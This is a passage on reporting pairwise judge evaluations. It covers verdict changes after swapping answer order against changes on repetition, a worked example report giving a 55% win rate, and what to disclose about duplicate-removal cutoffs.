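- how many verdicts changed when the evaluator sent the same prompt again
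- whether a disagreement between orders counts as a tie, and how ties enter the win rate
- how many pairs the evaluator dropped, and why

Verdicts can change even when the same prompt is repeated, so the number that change after a swap is hard to interpret on its own. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after a swap, and call the difference the excess. Two of their typed decision models, Tev1 and Solar Decide, both changed about 24% of their verdicts after a swap. Tev1 never changed a verdict on repetition, so its excess was 24 points. Solar Decide changed 9.5% of its verdicts on repetition, so its excess was about 14 points.

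A small repetition test can rule out a high level of noise. If none of 100 repeated prompts changes the verdict, the true rate of such changes is probably below 3%.

A sufficient statement for the comparison of A and B could be: "The judge compared A and B on 100 prompts in both orders, using 200 calls. It preferred A in both orders on 40 prompts, B in both orders on 30, and whichever answer came first on the other 30. Repeating the original order used another 100 calls and changed 2 verdicts. We dropped no prompts and counted each disagreement between orders as half a win for each system, which gave A a win rate of 55%."

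For duplicate removal, the evaluator should report the cutoff, the rule for combining each pair's two scores, the number of pairs that passed in only one order, and the method for turning pairs into groups. A few examples of pairs near the cutoff would also help readers judge whether the script deleted anything it should have kept.
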